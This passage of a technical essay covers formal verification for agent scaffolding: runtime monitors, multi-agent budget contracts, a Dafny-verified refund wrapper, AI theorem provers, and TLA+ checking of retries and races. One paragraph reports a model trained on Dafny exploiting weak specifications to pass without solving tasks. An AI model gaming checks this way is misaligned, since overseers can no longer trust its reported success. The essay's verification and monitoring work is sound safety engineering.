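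In their example, a controller keeps an aircraft near the center line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and the controller steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees from it. Let M be the controller together with the aircraft's motion, and P the safety property. The weakest assumption is the condition that a perception component satisfies exactly when M and that component together satisfy P. It constrains a component's surroundings just as Dijkstra's weakest precondition constrains the starting state.

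Păsăreanu and colleagues compute it from a finite description of M:

1. Add an error state that stands for any violation of P.
2. Work backwards and mark every state from which M can reach the error through steps that the perception component can't prevent.
3. Group the states that the chosen observations cannot tell apart. If one state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Allow any sequence that M can never produce, and remove the error state. The sequences that remain make up the weakest assumption.

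In the coarsest version, distance and heading have three ranges each, so there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is right of the line and heading further right, three of the nine are safe, the correct one and two wrong ones. All three make the controller steer left, which is the only safe command in that position. Testing TaxiNet against this requirement is fairer than demanding the exact position, because harmless errors don't count as failures. The assumption over estimates alone had 7 states, compared with 99 for M. With 101 distance ranges, it had 301, compared with 92,709 for M.

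Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption was infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed using the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when the estimates leave the permitted sequences. The monitor uses only the estimates, because the aircraft may have no other source for its true position, and this makes it stricter. They took error rates from 11,108 images and confirmed that the modelled system stayed safe with the monitor. Its safety no longer depended on the network's accuracy. The probability of a stop still approached 1 as runs grew longer, but more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

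The refund wrapper fits this description too. Without any checks in the wrapper, the weakest assumption that protects the invariant is that no call from the model takes `refunded` below 0 or above `paid`. Once the wrapper checks each call for this, the weakest assumption on the model becomes "true". Protecting the invariant is easier in the shop than in the aircraft because the wrapper can read the actual balance, and refusing one call doesn't stop the business.

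*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contrasts weakest assumptions, which do not depend on the network in use, with its own contracts, which do. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) returned to TaxiNet and counted errors separately for bright and dark images. In bright images, the network read one combination of position and heading correctly 964 times and confused it with a different heading 44 times. In dark images, the counts were 499 and 621, so an error rate measured only in bright images would have been far too low for dark ones.

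That method looks for an invariant bound ε on the error probability. If the bound holds before a scenario and no error occurs, it must still hold afterwards. Over n scenarios, the chance of no error is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound has the same formula as the classifier's and shrinks as n grows.

If a solver can handle the network, a proof may replace these estimates. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from the system's safety property. A neural-network solver checks the network against that specification, and a proof assistant handles the rest of the system. Real systems will often have proofs for some parts and only tests for others. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines both kinds of evidence through assume–guarantee contracts and records which evidence supports each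 system-level guarantee.

### Budgets divided among agents

An agent can also hand work to other agents, which then share its budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract for an agent has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and stopping conditions.

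Contracts for several agents add a conservation rule. If agent j consumes cⱼ of some resource and the whole system has a budget B, then c₁ + … + cₙ must be at most B. An orchestrating agent divides the budget into parts b₁, …, bₙ, and the scaffolding checks that these add up to at most B. The orchestrating agent usually keeps 10 to 15% in reserve, and what an agent doesn't use returns to a common pool. With 100,000 tokens, three agents might get 30,000 each, leaving 10,000 in the pool. If the first agent finishes after using 20,000, the pool rises to 20,000.

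A model may propose the division, since the check works for any proposal. Barke and Murali's list of specifications includes a similar rule for permissions, which requires a subagent's capabilities to be a subset of its parent's when it starts. By induction over the levels of delegation, no subagent starts with a capability that the top agent never had.

The sum of the parts bᵢ protects the sum actually consumed only if each agent stays within its own part. Here the guarantee weakens, because the scaffolding learns how many tokens a model call used only after the call returns. It can refuse the next call but can't interrupt the current one. In the four experiments, Ye and Tan used two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

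| Task | What differed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and reviewing code, 70 problems | 50,000 tokens and at most 3 rounds, against no token limit and at most 6 rounds | 3,461 tokens on average against 34,606; 52.9% solved against 60.0% |
| Research by three agents, 50 topics | Budgets and limits per tool, against none | Allocations never exceeded the total; one agent used 56,000 of its 40,000 tokens |
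| Logic puzzles, 50 problems | Three modes with increasing time and reasoning effort | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens; one agent without a contract never submitted anything |

Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation rule in the research task, but they count only what the orchestrator allocated. One agent exceeded its budget by 16,000 tokens before the monitor stopped it, and a reserve of 10 to 15% of the 100,000-token total would not have covered the excess. If the provider enforces a maximum output length, the scaffolding could do better by refusing any call that might exceed the remaining budget.

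The lower cap on rounds and the budget messages in the prompts probably explain most of the 90% reduction in token use on the code task, since average use was far below the 50,000-token budget. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, which suggests that a few runs with very high token use account for much of the difference. The drop in solved problems was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to show that the limits don't reduce the number solved.

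On the puzzles, the drop in time-outs alone could explain the improvement. The time-out rate fell from 26% in the fastest mode to 10% in the slowest, and the success rate rose by the same 16 points. One version of the paper gives time limits of 8, 10 and 30 seconds, while another gives 30, 60 and 90.

The version with the longer limits, *Agent Contracts* (2026), distinguishes soft from hard enforcement. Soft enforcement tells the model how much budget remains, which works only if the model acts on that information. In hard enforcement, an external monitor halts the agent between actions, and only this method works whatever the model outputs.

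### An assumption lost when code was reused

A contract proved for one system may not help in another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a component's verified properties contribute to the safety of the whole system only when its assumptions are also justified. The best-known failure of this kind is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the rocket left its path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) attributes the failure to the simultaneous failure of both inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's motion.

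Their software came from Ariane 4. It converted a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. To save computing time, the developers had protected only four of seven variables against overflow. They left the horizontal bias unprotected because their analysis showed that it would stay small enough. The analysis was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed, and the computers shut down, as their specification required after any such error, although the calculation no longer served a purpose after lift-off.

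Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a reuse specification error. The limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code, and they proposed writing it there as a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They thought this would probably have saved the rocket. They doubted that the tests would have stayed on in flight, given the limited computing power. They mainly hoped that a quality team would have checked every call against the precondition and noticed that Ariane 5 violated it.

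Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, found faults in the proposed precondition. It took an integer as input, but the failure occurred in the conversion to an integer, so the program would have crashed before checking it. The precondition also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted negative numbers that did not fit in 16 bits. Even a correct precondition would have needed a reviewer who knew the new Ariane 5 trajectory, but the project partners had agreed to leave that data out of the unit's specification. Garlington argued that testing the integrated system with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault without any contract. Jézéquel later replied that the original article had been much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

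Garlington seems right that "probably yes" claims too much. The limit on the horizontal bias is only the assumption A, and checking it also requires the trajectory, which shows what the new rocket guarantees. But the Inquiry Board, which Garlington quotes, concluded that a mandatory statement of the unit's operating limits would have helped to reveal the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. That supports a more modest version of Jézéquel and Meyer's case: a written assumption gives the next team something definite to check. The proof of the shop's refund wrapper also depends on a written assumption, that calls arrive one at a time. If the shop adopts an agent loop that sends calls in parallel, the proof no longer applies, even though the wrapper's code hasn't changed.

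## Proving code against its contract before it is deployed

The proof for the refund wrapper treated amounts as whole numbers of any size. Most programming languages store them in a fixed number of bits, so the problem Hoare noted with large numbers arises here. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2147483647, and in languages such as Java and Go, adding 1 to it wraps around to −2147483648.

### A refund that overflows

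Suppose the wrapper uses 32-bit integers and tests `refunded + amount <= paid`. Order A17 has 80 euros paid and 30 refunded, and the model outputs a call to refund 2147483647 euros. The true sum is 2147483677, but 32-bit addition gives −2147483619. That is less than 80, so the test passes. The tool issues a payment order for more than two billion euros and stores the negative number as the new refunded total. The call also passes the refund schema, which sets a minimum for the amount but no maximum.

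Ordinary tests will probably miss this fault. It never occurs on an order with no earlier refunds, and when 30 euros have already been refunded, only the 30 largest amounts cause it.

The fix is to test `amount <= paid - refunded`. For A17, the right-hand side is 50. The two tests are equivalent for ordinary whole numbers, but the new one can't overflow as long as 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, the same invariant that stops the shop from refunding more than it was paid, because `paid - refunded` then lies between 0 and `paid`.

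Here is the repaired function in Dafny, a programming language with contracts built in. It covers only the arithmetic and leaves out the owner and the ledger:

```dafny
newtype int32 = x: int | -2147483648 <= x <= 2147483647

method Refund(paid: int32, refunded: int32, amount: int32)
    returns (ok: bool, total: int32)
  requires 0 <= refunded <= paid
  ensures  0 <= total <= paid
  ensures  ok ==> total as int == refunded as int + amount as int
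  ensures  !ok ==> total == refunded
  ensures  ok <==> 0 < amount && refunded as int + amount as int <= paid as int
{
  if 0 < amount && amount <= paid - refunded {
    return true, refunded + amount;
  }
  return false, refunded;
}
```

`total` is the refunded total after the call. `as int` converts a value to an integer of unlimited size, so the contract uses ordinary arithmetic even though the code doesn't. The last `ensures` line rules out a function that refuses every request.

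### From annotated code to a formula

Dafny is a deductive verifier, which means that it proves code correct by turning it into logic:

1. The programmer writes the code and its contract, as above.
2. The verifier computes a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true for all values, the code meets its contract. The computation works backwards through the code, like the weakest-precondition calculation for the spending counter.
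3. The verifier negates the formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether values exist that make a formula true.
4. If no such values exist, the proof is complete. If the solver finds some, they usually describe an input on which the code breaks its contract. The solver may also run out of time, which settles nothing.

Take the faulty test on a machine that wraps, and write ⊕ for 32-bit addition. When the wrapper accepts a refund, the verification condition includes this:

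```
if    0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid  and  0 < amount  and  refunded ⊕ amount ≤ paid
then  0 ≤ refunded ⊕ amount ≤ paid
```

The solver looks for values that make the first line true and the second false. The values 80, 30 and 2147483647 for `paid`, `refunded` and `amount` do this. If ⊕ were ordinary addition, no such values would exist, since the sum of a non-negative and a positive number is positive. The earlier proof was therefore correct for whole numbers but didn't apply to this program.

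For the repaired function, the verifier has to prove these facts, among others:

- `paid - refunded` fits into 32 bits. The `requires` line puts it between 0 and `paid`.
- `refunded + amount` fits into 32 bits. The test has just established that `amount` is at most `paid - refunded`, so the sum is at most `paid`.
- The new total lies between 0 and `paid`, for the same reason.

Dafny's verifier requires a proof that every `int32` result stays in range, rather than letting the value wrap. A programmer who put the old test back would get an error at the addition inside the `if`. Deleting the `requires` line would also cause an error, because `paid - refunded` overflows when `paid` is 2147483647 and `refunded` is −1.

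### Why loops need invariants

A model's reply may contain several refund calls for the same order. This method processes them one after another:

```dafny
method RefundAll(paid: int32, start: int32, amounts: seq<int32>)
    returns (total: int32)
  requires 0 <= start <= paid
  ensures  0 <= total <= paid
{
  total := start;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |amounts|
    invariant 0 <= i
    invariant 0 <= total <= paid
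  {
    var ok: bool;
    ok, total := Refund(paid, total, amounts[i]);
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The list can have any length, so the verifier can't check the passes one by one and uses Hoare's loop rule instead. At the start of each pass, the only facts the verifier can use about the variables the loop changes are the invariants and the loop's condition.

Without the second invariant, the verifier couldn't assume at the start of a pass that `total` is between 0 and `paid`, so it couldn't prove the precondition of `Refund` and would reject the method even though the code is correct. Someone therefore has to find a condition that is strong enough to prove the result and still true after every pass. This one is easy to find because it is the shop's own invariant, but a sorting routine or a parser can need much longer ones.

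The verifier checks the call to `Refund` using only that method's contract, so the proof of `RefundAll` still holds if `Refund` gets a new body that meets the same contract.

### How the methods compare

Deductive verification is one of several ways to check code before anyone uses it:

| Method | What it covers | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type systems, as in Java or Rust | Simple properties on every run, such as "this value is an integer" | Little beyond declaring the types | Most can't express `refunded ≤ paid`, and some languages let programmers bypass the checks |
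| Property-based testing | A stated condition, on many generated inputs | Writing the condition and a generator of inputs | It misses rare inputs |
| Bounded model checking (CBMC for C, Kani for Rust) | All inputs, for runs up to a chosen number of loop passes | A short test harness, and solver time that grows with the bound | Faults beyond the bound remain, or the solver runs out of time or memory |
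| Deductive verifiers (Dafny, Verus for Rust, Frama-C for C) | All inputs and any number of passes | Contracts, loop invariants and hints for the solver | The solver gives up on a true condition, or a small edit breaks the proof |
| Proof assistants (Lean, Rocq, Isabelle) | Anything that people can state and prove mathematically | The most expert work | The proof stays unfinished, or needs repair after each change |

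The overflow shows the difference between testing and proof. If a test generator picks positive 32-bit amounts at random for an order with 30 euros refunded, each try has about a 1 in 70 million chance of finding the fault. A generator that favours extreme values would find it almost immediately, but only if it also creates partly refunded orders.

A bounded model checker turns the program into one large formula, with each loop copied out a fixed number of times, and uses a solver to search for a counterexample. It would not need loop invariants or depend on luck to find a violation. `Refund` contains no loop, so the check covers all 2⁹⁶ combinations of its three inputs. With a bound of ten passes, a check of `RefundAll` covers every list of up to ten amounts, which would be enough if the parser rejected longer lists.

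Tan (2026) observes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. Automation can also make proofs fragile. Lean's developers recall that pipelines built on the SMT solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but whole-program proofs broke after minor edits to the code. The solver searches by rules of thumb, so a harmless change can send the search in a different direction.

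A new version of the tool can have the same effect. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes seven-year-old code for moving data between memory buffers, written in SPARK, a provable form of the Ada language. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could not prove it. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and gave the job to an AI agent. He works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but admitting that old proofs stop working is unlikely to help sell them.

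For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use verifiers or proof assistants and analysed 29 of the interviews. The participants thought automation saves effort but takes away control. Twenty-two considered how critical the software is when deciding whether to verify it, and eleven thought verification feasible only with well-defined requirements. One called verification "ridiculously expensive". More than half of the participants develop such tools themselves, so the sample is probably biased in favour of verification, which makes the complaints about cost more credible.

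By these criteria, the refund wrapper is a good candidate for proof. It moves money, its rules are definite, and the code is short and rarely changes. Prompt assembly may be short, but it meets none of the other criteria.

Deductive verifiers and proof assistants are also becoming less distinct. Velvet, for example, is a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean. According to Lean's developers, it used to run about three times slower than Dafny, but after a redesign of its underlying framework it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These results are preliminary and come from the organisation that built the framework.

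Choosing and installing a verifier also takes expertise. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz wrote instructions that give coding agents access to more than 60 verifiers and the results of verification competitions. In one demonstration, a user asked whether a C program with a linked list was free of memory errors. Without the instructions, the agent used the compiler's built-in checks, which cover only the runs the agent tries. With the instructions, it chose the verifier that had ranked first on linked lists in the 2026 competition. The agent answered correctly both times, but it had a proof only when it used the verifier.

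### Carrying a contract from one verifier to another

Suppose the shop's login service is written in Java and its refund tool in Rust. Each language has its own verifiers, and each verifier has its own notation for contracts. To use the refund contract in both programs, someone has to write it twice and keep the versions consistent.

Contract-LIB is a proposed common format for this. Ernst, Pfeifer and Ulbrich, in *Contract-LIB*, start from the observation that verifiers disagree about how to describe computer memory but largely agree about mathematical objects such as numbers, sequences and maps. Their format therefore describes only the mathematical side. It extends SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, with one command that declares the abstract state of a component and another that defines a contract. In this notation, the refund contract looks like this:

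```
(declare-abstractions ((Order 0))
  (((Order (paid Int) (refunded Int)))))

(define-contract refund
  ((this (inout Order)) (amount (in Int)))
  (((and (< 0 amount) (<= (+ (refunded this) amount) (paid this)))
    (and (= (refunded this) (+ (old (refunded this)) amount))
         (= (paid this) (old (paid this)))))
   ((or (<= amount 0) (> (+ (refunded this) amount) (paid this)))
    (= this (old this)))))
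```

`inout` means the call may change the order, and `in` means it can't change the amount. The contract has two pairs of conditions. In the first, a valid request increases `refunded` and doesn't change `paid`. In the second, an invalid request changes nothing.

`Int` stands for whole numbers of any size, so the contract deliberately leaves out the overflow. Java and Rust verifiers can both import the contract, but each has to link the abstract order to the actual data in memory and prove that the 32-bit arithmetic agrees with it. Ernst and colleagues illustrate the same division with a method that adds an element to a linked list. They wrote its contract for three verifiers, and in all three the main condition is that the new content equals the old content followed by the new element. The rules about which memory the method may change differ between the verifiers, and in one they are implicit.

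The first version of Contract-LIB leaves out exceptions and contracts over sequences of events. It can't yet express the rule that an agent may retrieve an order only after the customer has logged in, unless the state records the login. Tool support was also preliminary, consisting of a small Java library that other verifiers could build on. Contract-LIB would save work mainly where several verifiers already handle parts of one system, which is still unusual.

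### Components that people have verified

A sandbox depends on an operating-system kernel or a virtual machine monitor to keep programs apart. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, whose proof is in Isabelle. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the proof at 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of code verified per person per year.

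This ratio is at the high end. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. Tan gives 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code as a common range. Even at 3 to 1, a coding agent's harness of 50,000 lines would need 150,000 lines of proof. It makes sense to verify the permission check and the tools that move money, and to keep them separate from the rest of the code.

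Verifying Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor behind AWS's Lambda service, takes less work. Its developers use Kani to check selected Rust code, including the limiter that caps how much data a virtual machine may transfer. This limiter closely resembles the spending counter. Kani needs no separate proof text, so most of the effort goes into writing harnesses and keeping the checks fast enough to run regularly. The results apply only to the selected code, within the bounds of the checks.

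SampCert, verified in Lean, shows that a proof can cover subtle mathematics in working software. It generates the random noise used in differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any one person. Small errors in this noise can destroy the privacy guarantee, and an earlier attack exploited one kind of error in floating-point implementations. According to Lean's developers, SampCert contains more than 12,000 lines of proof. AWS uses it in a product for sharing data. For one type of noise, SampCert runs more than twice as fast as an established unverified library.

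Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions, and the team proves theorems about the translation. The engineers write ordinary safe Rust rather than a special verification language, and they keep optimising the code for particular processors while the team adapts the proofs to the changes. Son Ho, who works on the project, claims that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it". This is his impression rather than a measurement, but it contrasts with seL4, where verifying the code took longer than writing it.

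Cedar, AWS's language for authorization rules, is the closest analogue to an agent's permission check. Tan describes how AWS wrote a Lean specification of Cedar and tests it against the Rust version that runs in production. The proofs apply only to the Lean version. This approach takes much less work than proving the production code correct, but the two versions could still disagree in ways the tests miss.

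### What AI provers have changed

Writing proofs suits language models unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if they invent nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A bad proof only wastes computing time, as long as the model can't change the statement it has to prove.

The strongest published results are recent. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, combined Anthropic's Fable-5 model with a program that lets it split a proof into parts and pass them to copies of itself. The system, EasyProver, has to leave the theorem unchanged and can't add axioms or leave gaps. A task counts as resolved if the system proves the statement or proves that it is false:

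| Set of tasks | Earlier published result | EasyProver, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERINA, 189 programming tasks | 4.9% proved (2025) | 100% resolved |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 62.3% proved (2026) | 100% resolved |
| CLEVER, 161 programming tasks | 54.0% proved (2026) | 79.0% resolved, of the 143 tasks that worked in its version of Lean |
| NTP4VC, 600 verification conditions | At most 3.0% proved (2026) | 99.5% resolved |

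The last row is the most relevant here because it consists of verification conditions from industrial code, similar to those for the refund function. EasyProver proved 588 of them and refuted 9. The comparison with earlier systems isn't entirely fair, since they used weaker models and different numbers of attempts. On VERINA, the company Harmonic had already resolved 96.8% in 2025. Ganguly and colleagues also didn't test Fable-5 without their system, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the model. The hardest proofs took more than 300 subagents in a single run.

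Because few problems in these sets remain unsolved, the same team built a harder set. An agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements to prove about the Lean code. The proofs must handle loops and fixed-width integers, so they must rule out overflows like the one in the refund wrapper. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts.

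Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a language model wrote them, so 52.7% is probably a low estimate of the share of true statements that EasyProver can prove. The puzzles also involve harder algorithms than most scaffolding. `Refund` contains two comparisons and an addition, so an SMT solver can prove it without a language model. AI provers matter more for code such as parsers, whose proofs require loop invariants that are difficult to find.

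Success rates also depend on the quality of the given specifications. Tan trained a model to write verified Dafny programs, and its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the rise came from the model exploiting specifications so weak that a program could satisfy them without solving the problem. After Tan removed such tasks and let the model learn over several attempts at each problem, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

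Whole systems are harder to verify than single functions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reviews results for Verus, including a comparison of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Rust projects. The best combination of model and agent solved more than 80% of them. Those tasks supply the surrounding program, whereas in *Vero* (2026) agents write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module projects. The study concludes that agents struggle with organising a whole project rather than with individual proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which used Claude Code to verify published algorithms, reports that proving each obligation separately wasn't enough, because the complete program also had to pass under Dafny's normal settings.

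AI can still save a lot of human time. Lean's developers report that Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker in Move, a language for smart contracts, in 27 working days. The verification came to 39,000 lines of Lean and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while new proof strategies still needed human insight. If that estimate is right, a speed-up of four or five times would change which projects are worth verifying.

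The largest effort so far came in October 2026, when a team working with the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements that 239 entry points don't crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. Each theorem covers every input that meets its conditions, whereas a fuzz test covers only the inputs it has time to try.

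This difference mattered in practice. Years of fuzzing had missed one of the bugs that emerged, in an image decoder, because it appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V processors, and only to single-threaded programs in a simplified version of Linux. They total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so the checker will go through them instead of a person.

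Fuzz tests made this possible because checking that a library doesn't crash requires almost no knowledge of what it is for, whereas writing the refund contract requires knowing what a refund is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how much such knowledge helps. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 examine old versions of four programs containing 21 known logic bugs (violations of a program's own rules). When the model tried to prove the code correct informally, without a proof checker, it found 8 of the bugs from the source code alone. It found all 21 when the researchers also told it which invariant the code was supposed to preserve.

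## Model checking retries, time-outs and parallel agents

A proof that the refund function meets its contract covers one call at a time, but the outcome for the customer depends on the whole run, including lost messages and other agents working on the same order. Wayne (2026), in *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, calls this problem feature interaction. Several parts each satisfy their own properties, but together they break a property of the whole system.

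Suppose order A17 again has 80 euros paid and 30 refunded. An agent means to refund 20 euros for a cup, and the tool's reply goes missing:

| Step | What happens | `refunded` | Received for the cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent requests a refund of 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | The tool pays, but its reply never arrives | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | After a time-out, the agent sends the request again | 50 | 20 |
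| 4 | The tool pays again, and the reply arrives | 70 | 40 |

Both calls satisfy the refund contract, since 50 and 70 are within the limit of 80. The ledger is also correct, with two entries of 20, but the shop owed 20 euros and paid 40.

Now suppose two agents each want to refund 50 euros on A17, and the tool reads the total in one step and writes the new total in another:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | `refunded` | Money paid out |
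| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads 30 | | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | | Reads 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | Pays 50, writes 80 | | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | | Pays 50, writes 80 | 80 | 130 |

The shop has paid out 130 euros on an order of 80. The database still shows 80, so a check that `refunded` is at most `paid` would pass. The earlier proof for any sequence of calls doesn't cover this run because it applies only when calls don't interleave. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on agents that share changing data, defines the general pattern, in which two agents read the same version and both commit changes based on it, without the second agent rereading after the first commits.

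### Searching every run

A model checker can find both runs automatically. It usually works on a description of the system, not on the program itself. The description lists the variables, the states in which a run may start, and the steps that may lead from one state to the next. TLA+ is a widely used language for such descriptions, and TLC is a model checker for it. In a simplified TLA+ style, the refund tool looks like this:

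```
Init    ==  /\ refunded = 30
            /\ for every agent a: at[a] = "start", seen[a] = 0, got[a] = 0

Read(a) ==  /\ at[a] = "start"
            /\ seen'[a] = refunded
            /\ at'[a] = "read"

Pay(a)  ==  /\ at[a] = "read"
            /\ want[a] <= 80 - seen[a]
            /\ refunded' = seen[a] + want[a]
            /\ got'[a] = got[a] + want[a]
            /\ at'[a] \in {"done", "start"}

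Next    ==  some agent a takes the step Read(a) or Pay(a)

Once    ==  for every agent a: got[a] <= want[a]
Limit   ==  30 + Sum(got) <= 80
```

The sign `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `want[a]` is the amount agent a means to refund, and `got[a]` is the money the tool has paid at that agent's request. The last line of `Pay` covers lost replies. If the reply arrives, the agent is done. Otherwise it goes back to the start and tries again. A full TLA+ specification must also list everything a step leaves unchanged, as the frame condition does in the refund contract. The sketch omits those lines. An agent whose refund exceeds the limit stops.

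TLC normally uses breadth-first search. It starts from the initial states, computes every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. It stores the states it has visited and tests the invariants on each new state. It checks all shorter runs before it reaches a violation, so the run it reports is a shortest counterexample.

With one agent that wants 20 euros, the system has eight reachable states, and `Limit` holds in all of them. `Once` first fails after four steps: Read, Pay without a reply, Read, Pay. With two agents that want 50 euros each, `Once` holds, but `Limit` fails after Read(1), Read(2), Pay(1), Pay(2).

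If no replies go missing, the two agents' four steps can occur in six different orders. The tool overpays in four of them. In the other two, one agent finishes before the other begins, and the tool rejects the second refund. An ordinary test that makes two calls in a row covers only those two orders.

### A key for each refund and a single step for each check

An idempotency key is an identifier for one intended refund. The scaffolding creates it once and sends it with every attempt. The tool stores the keys it has used, and if it receives one again, it returns the original result without paying again. This restores `Once` but not `Limit`, because two agents issuing different refunds use different keys.

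To restore `Limit`, the tool must test the total and change it in one indivisible step. A database can do this with a single command:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 50
WHERE id = 'A17' AND paid - refunded >= 50
```

The tool pays only if the command changed a row. This repair alone does nothing about lost replies, since a second refund of 20 is still within the limit. With both repairs, `Read` and `Pay` merge into one step:

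```
Refund(a) ==  /\ at[a] = "start"
              /\ at'[a] \in {"done", "start"}
              /\ IF key[a] \in used
                 THEN nothing else changes
                 ELSE /\ want[a] <= 80 - refunded
                      /\ refunded' = refunded + want[a]
                      /\ got'[a] = got[a] + want[a]
                      /\ used' = used \cup {key[a]}
```

| Version of the tool | `Once`, one agent refunding 20 | `Limit`, two agents refunding 50 each |
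| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Fails | Fails |
| Key only | Holds | Fails |
| Single step only | Fails | Holds |
| Both | Holds | Holds |

The tool must look up the key before it tests the limit. Suppose it refunds 50 euros and the reply is lost. `refunded` is now 80, so a tool that tested the limit first would refuse the retry, and the agent would tell the customer the refund had failed.

A single database command is enough here because the tool does both the check and the write. Shared data that agents work on for minutes at a time is harder to protect. *CoAgent* (2026) aims for serializability, which means that the result of parallel work must match the result of running the agents one at a time in some order. Databases achieve this with locks, or by checking for conflicts before they commit. Both techniques assume that the system can hold back or overwrite data, but a change to a running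 server cluster takes effect only when an agent makes it. *Atomix* (2026) groups tool calls into transactions and delays irreversible effects until the transaction commits. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends taking the lock before an agent reads the data if a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate.

### How often agents repeat an action

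Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, measured duplicates in a simulator. Their agents ran on one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected four kinds of failure:

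- a time-out after the tool had received the request (5% at the low fault level, 20% at medium, 35% at high)
- a successful change that did not show up yet when the agent looked (5%, 15%, 25%)
- an action that took effect only in part (3%, 10%, 15%)
- a conflict with someone else's change (2%, 5%, 10%)

The baseline agent retried after an error without checking anything. The other agent had a wrapper around its tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waited and then checked whether the action's postcondition already held. It retried only if the postcondition was false, and it sent an idempotency key with each attempt. Each figure below comes from 25 runs:

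| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline → wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline → wrapper | p-value for duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% | 0.0157 |
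| Invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% | 0.0002 |

The invoice task shows why success rates are not enough. The baseline nearly always reached the right final state, but at the high fault level it repeated a write in three out of four runs. The paper says in one passage that the reduction in duplicates is significant in every setting, but two of the six p-values are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The baseline was also weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

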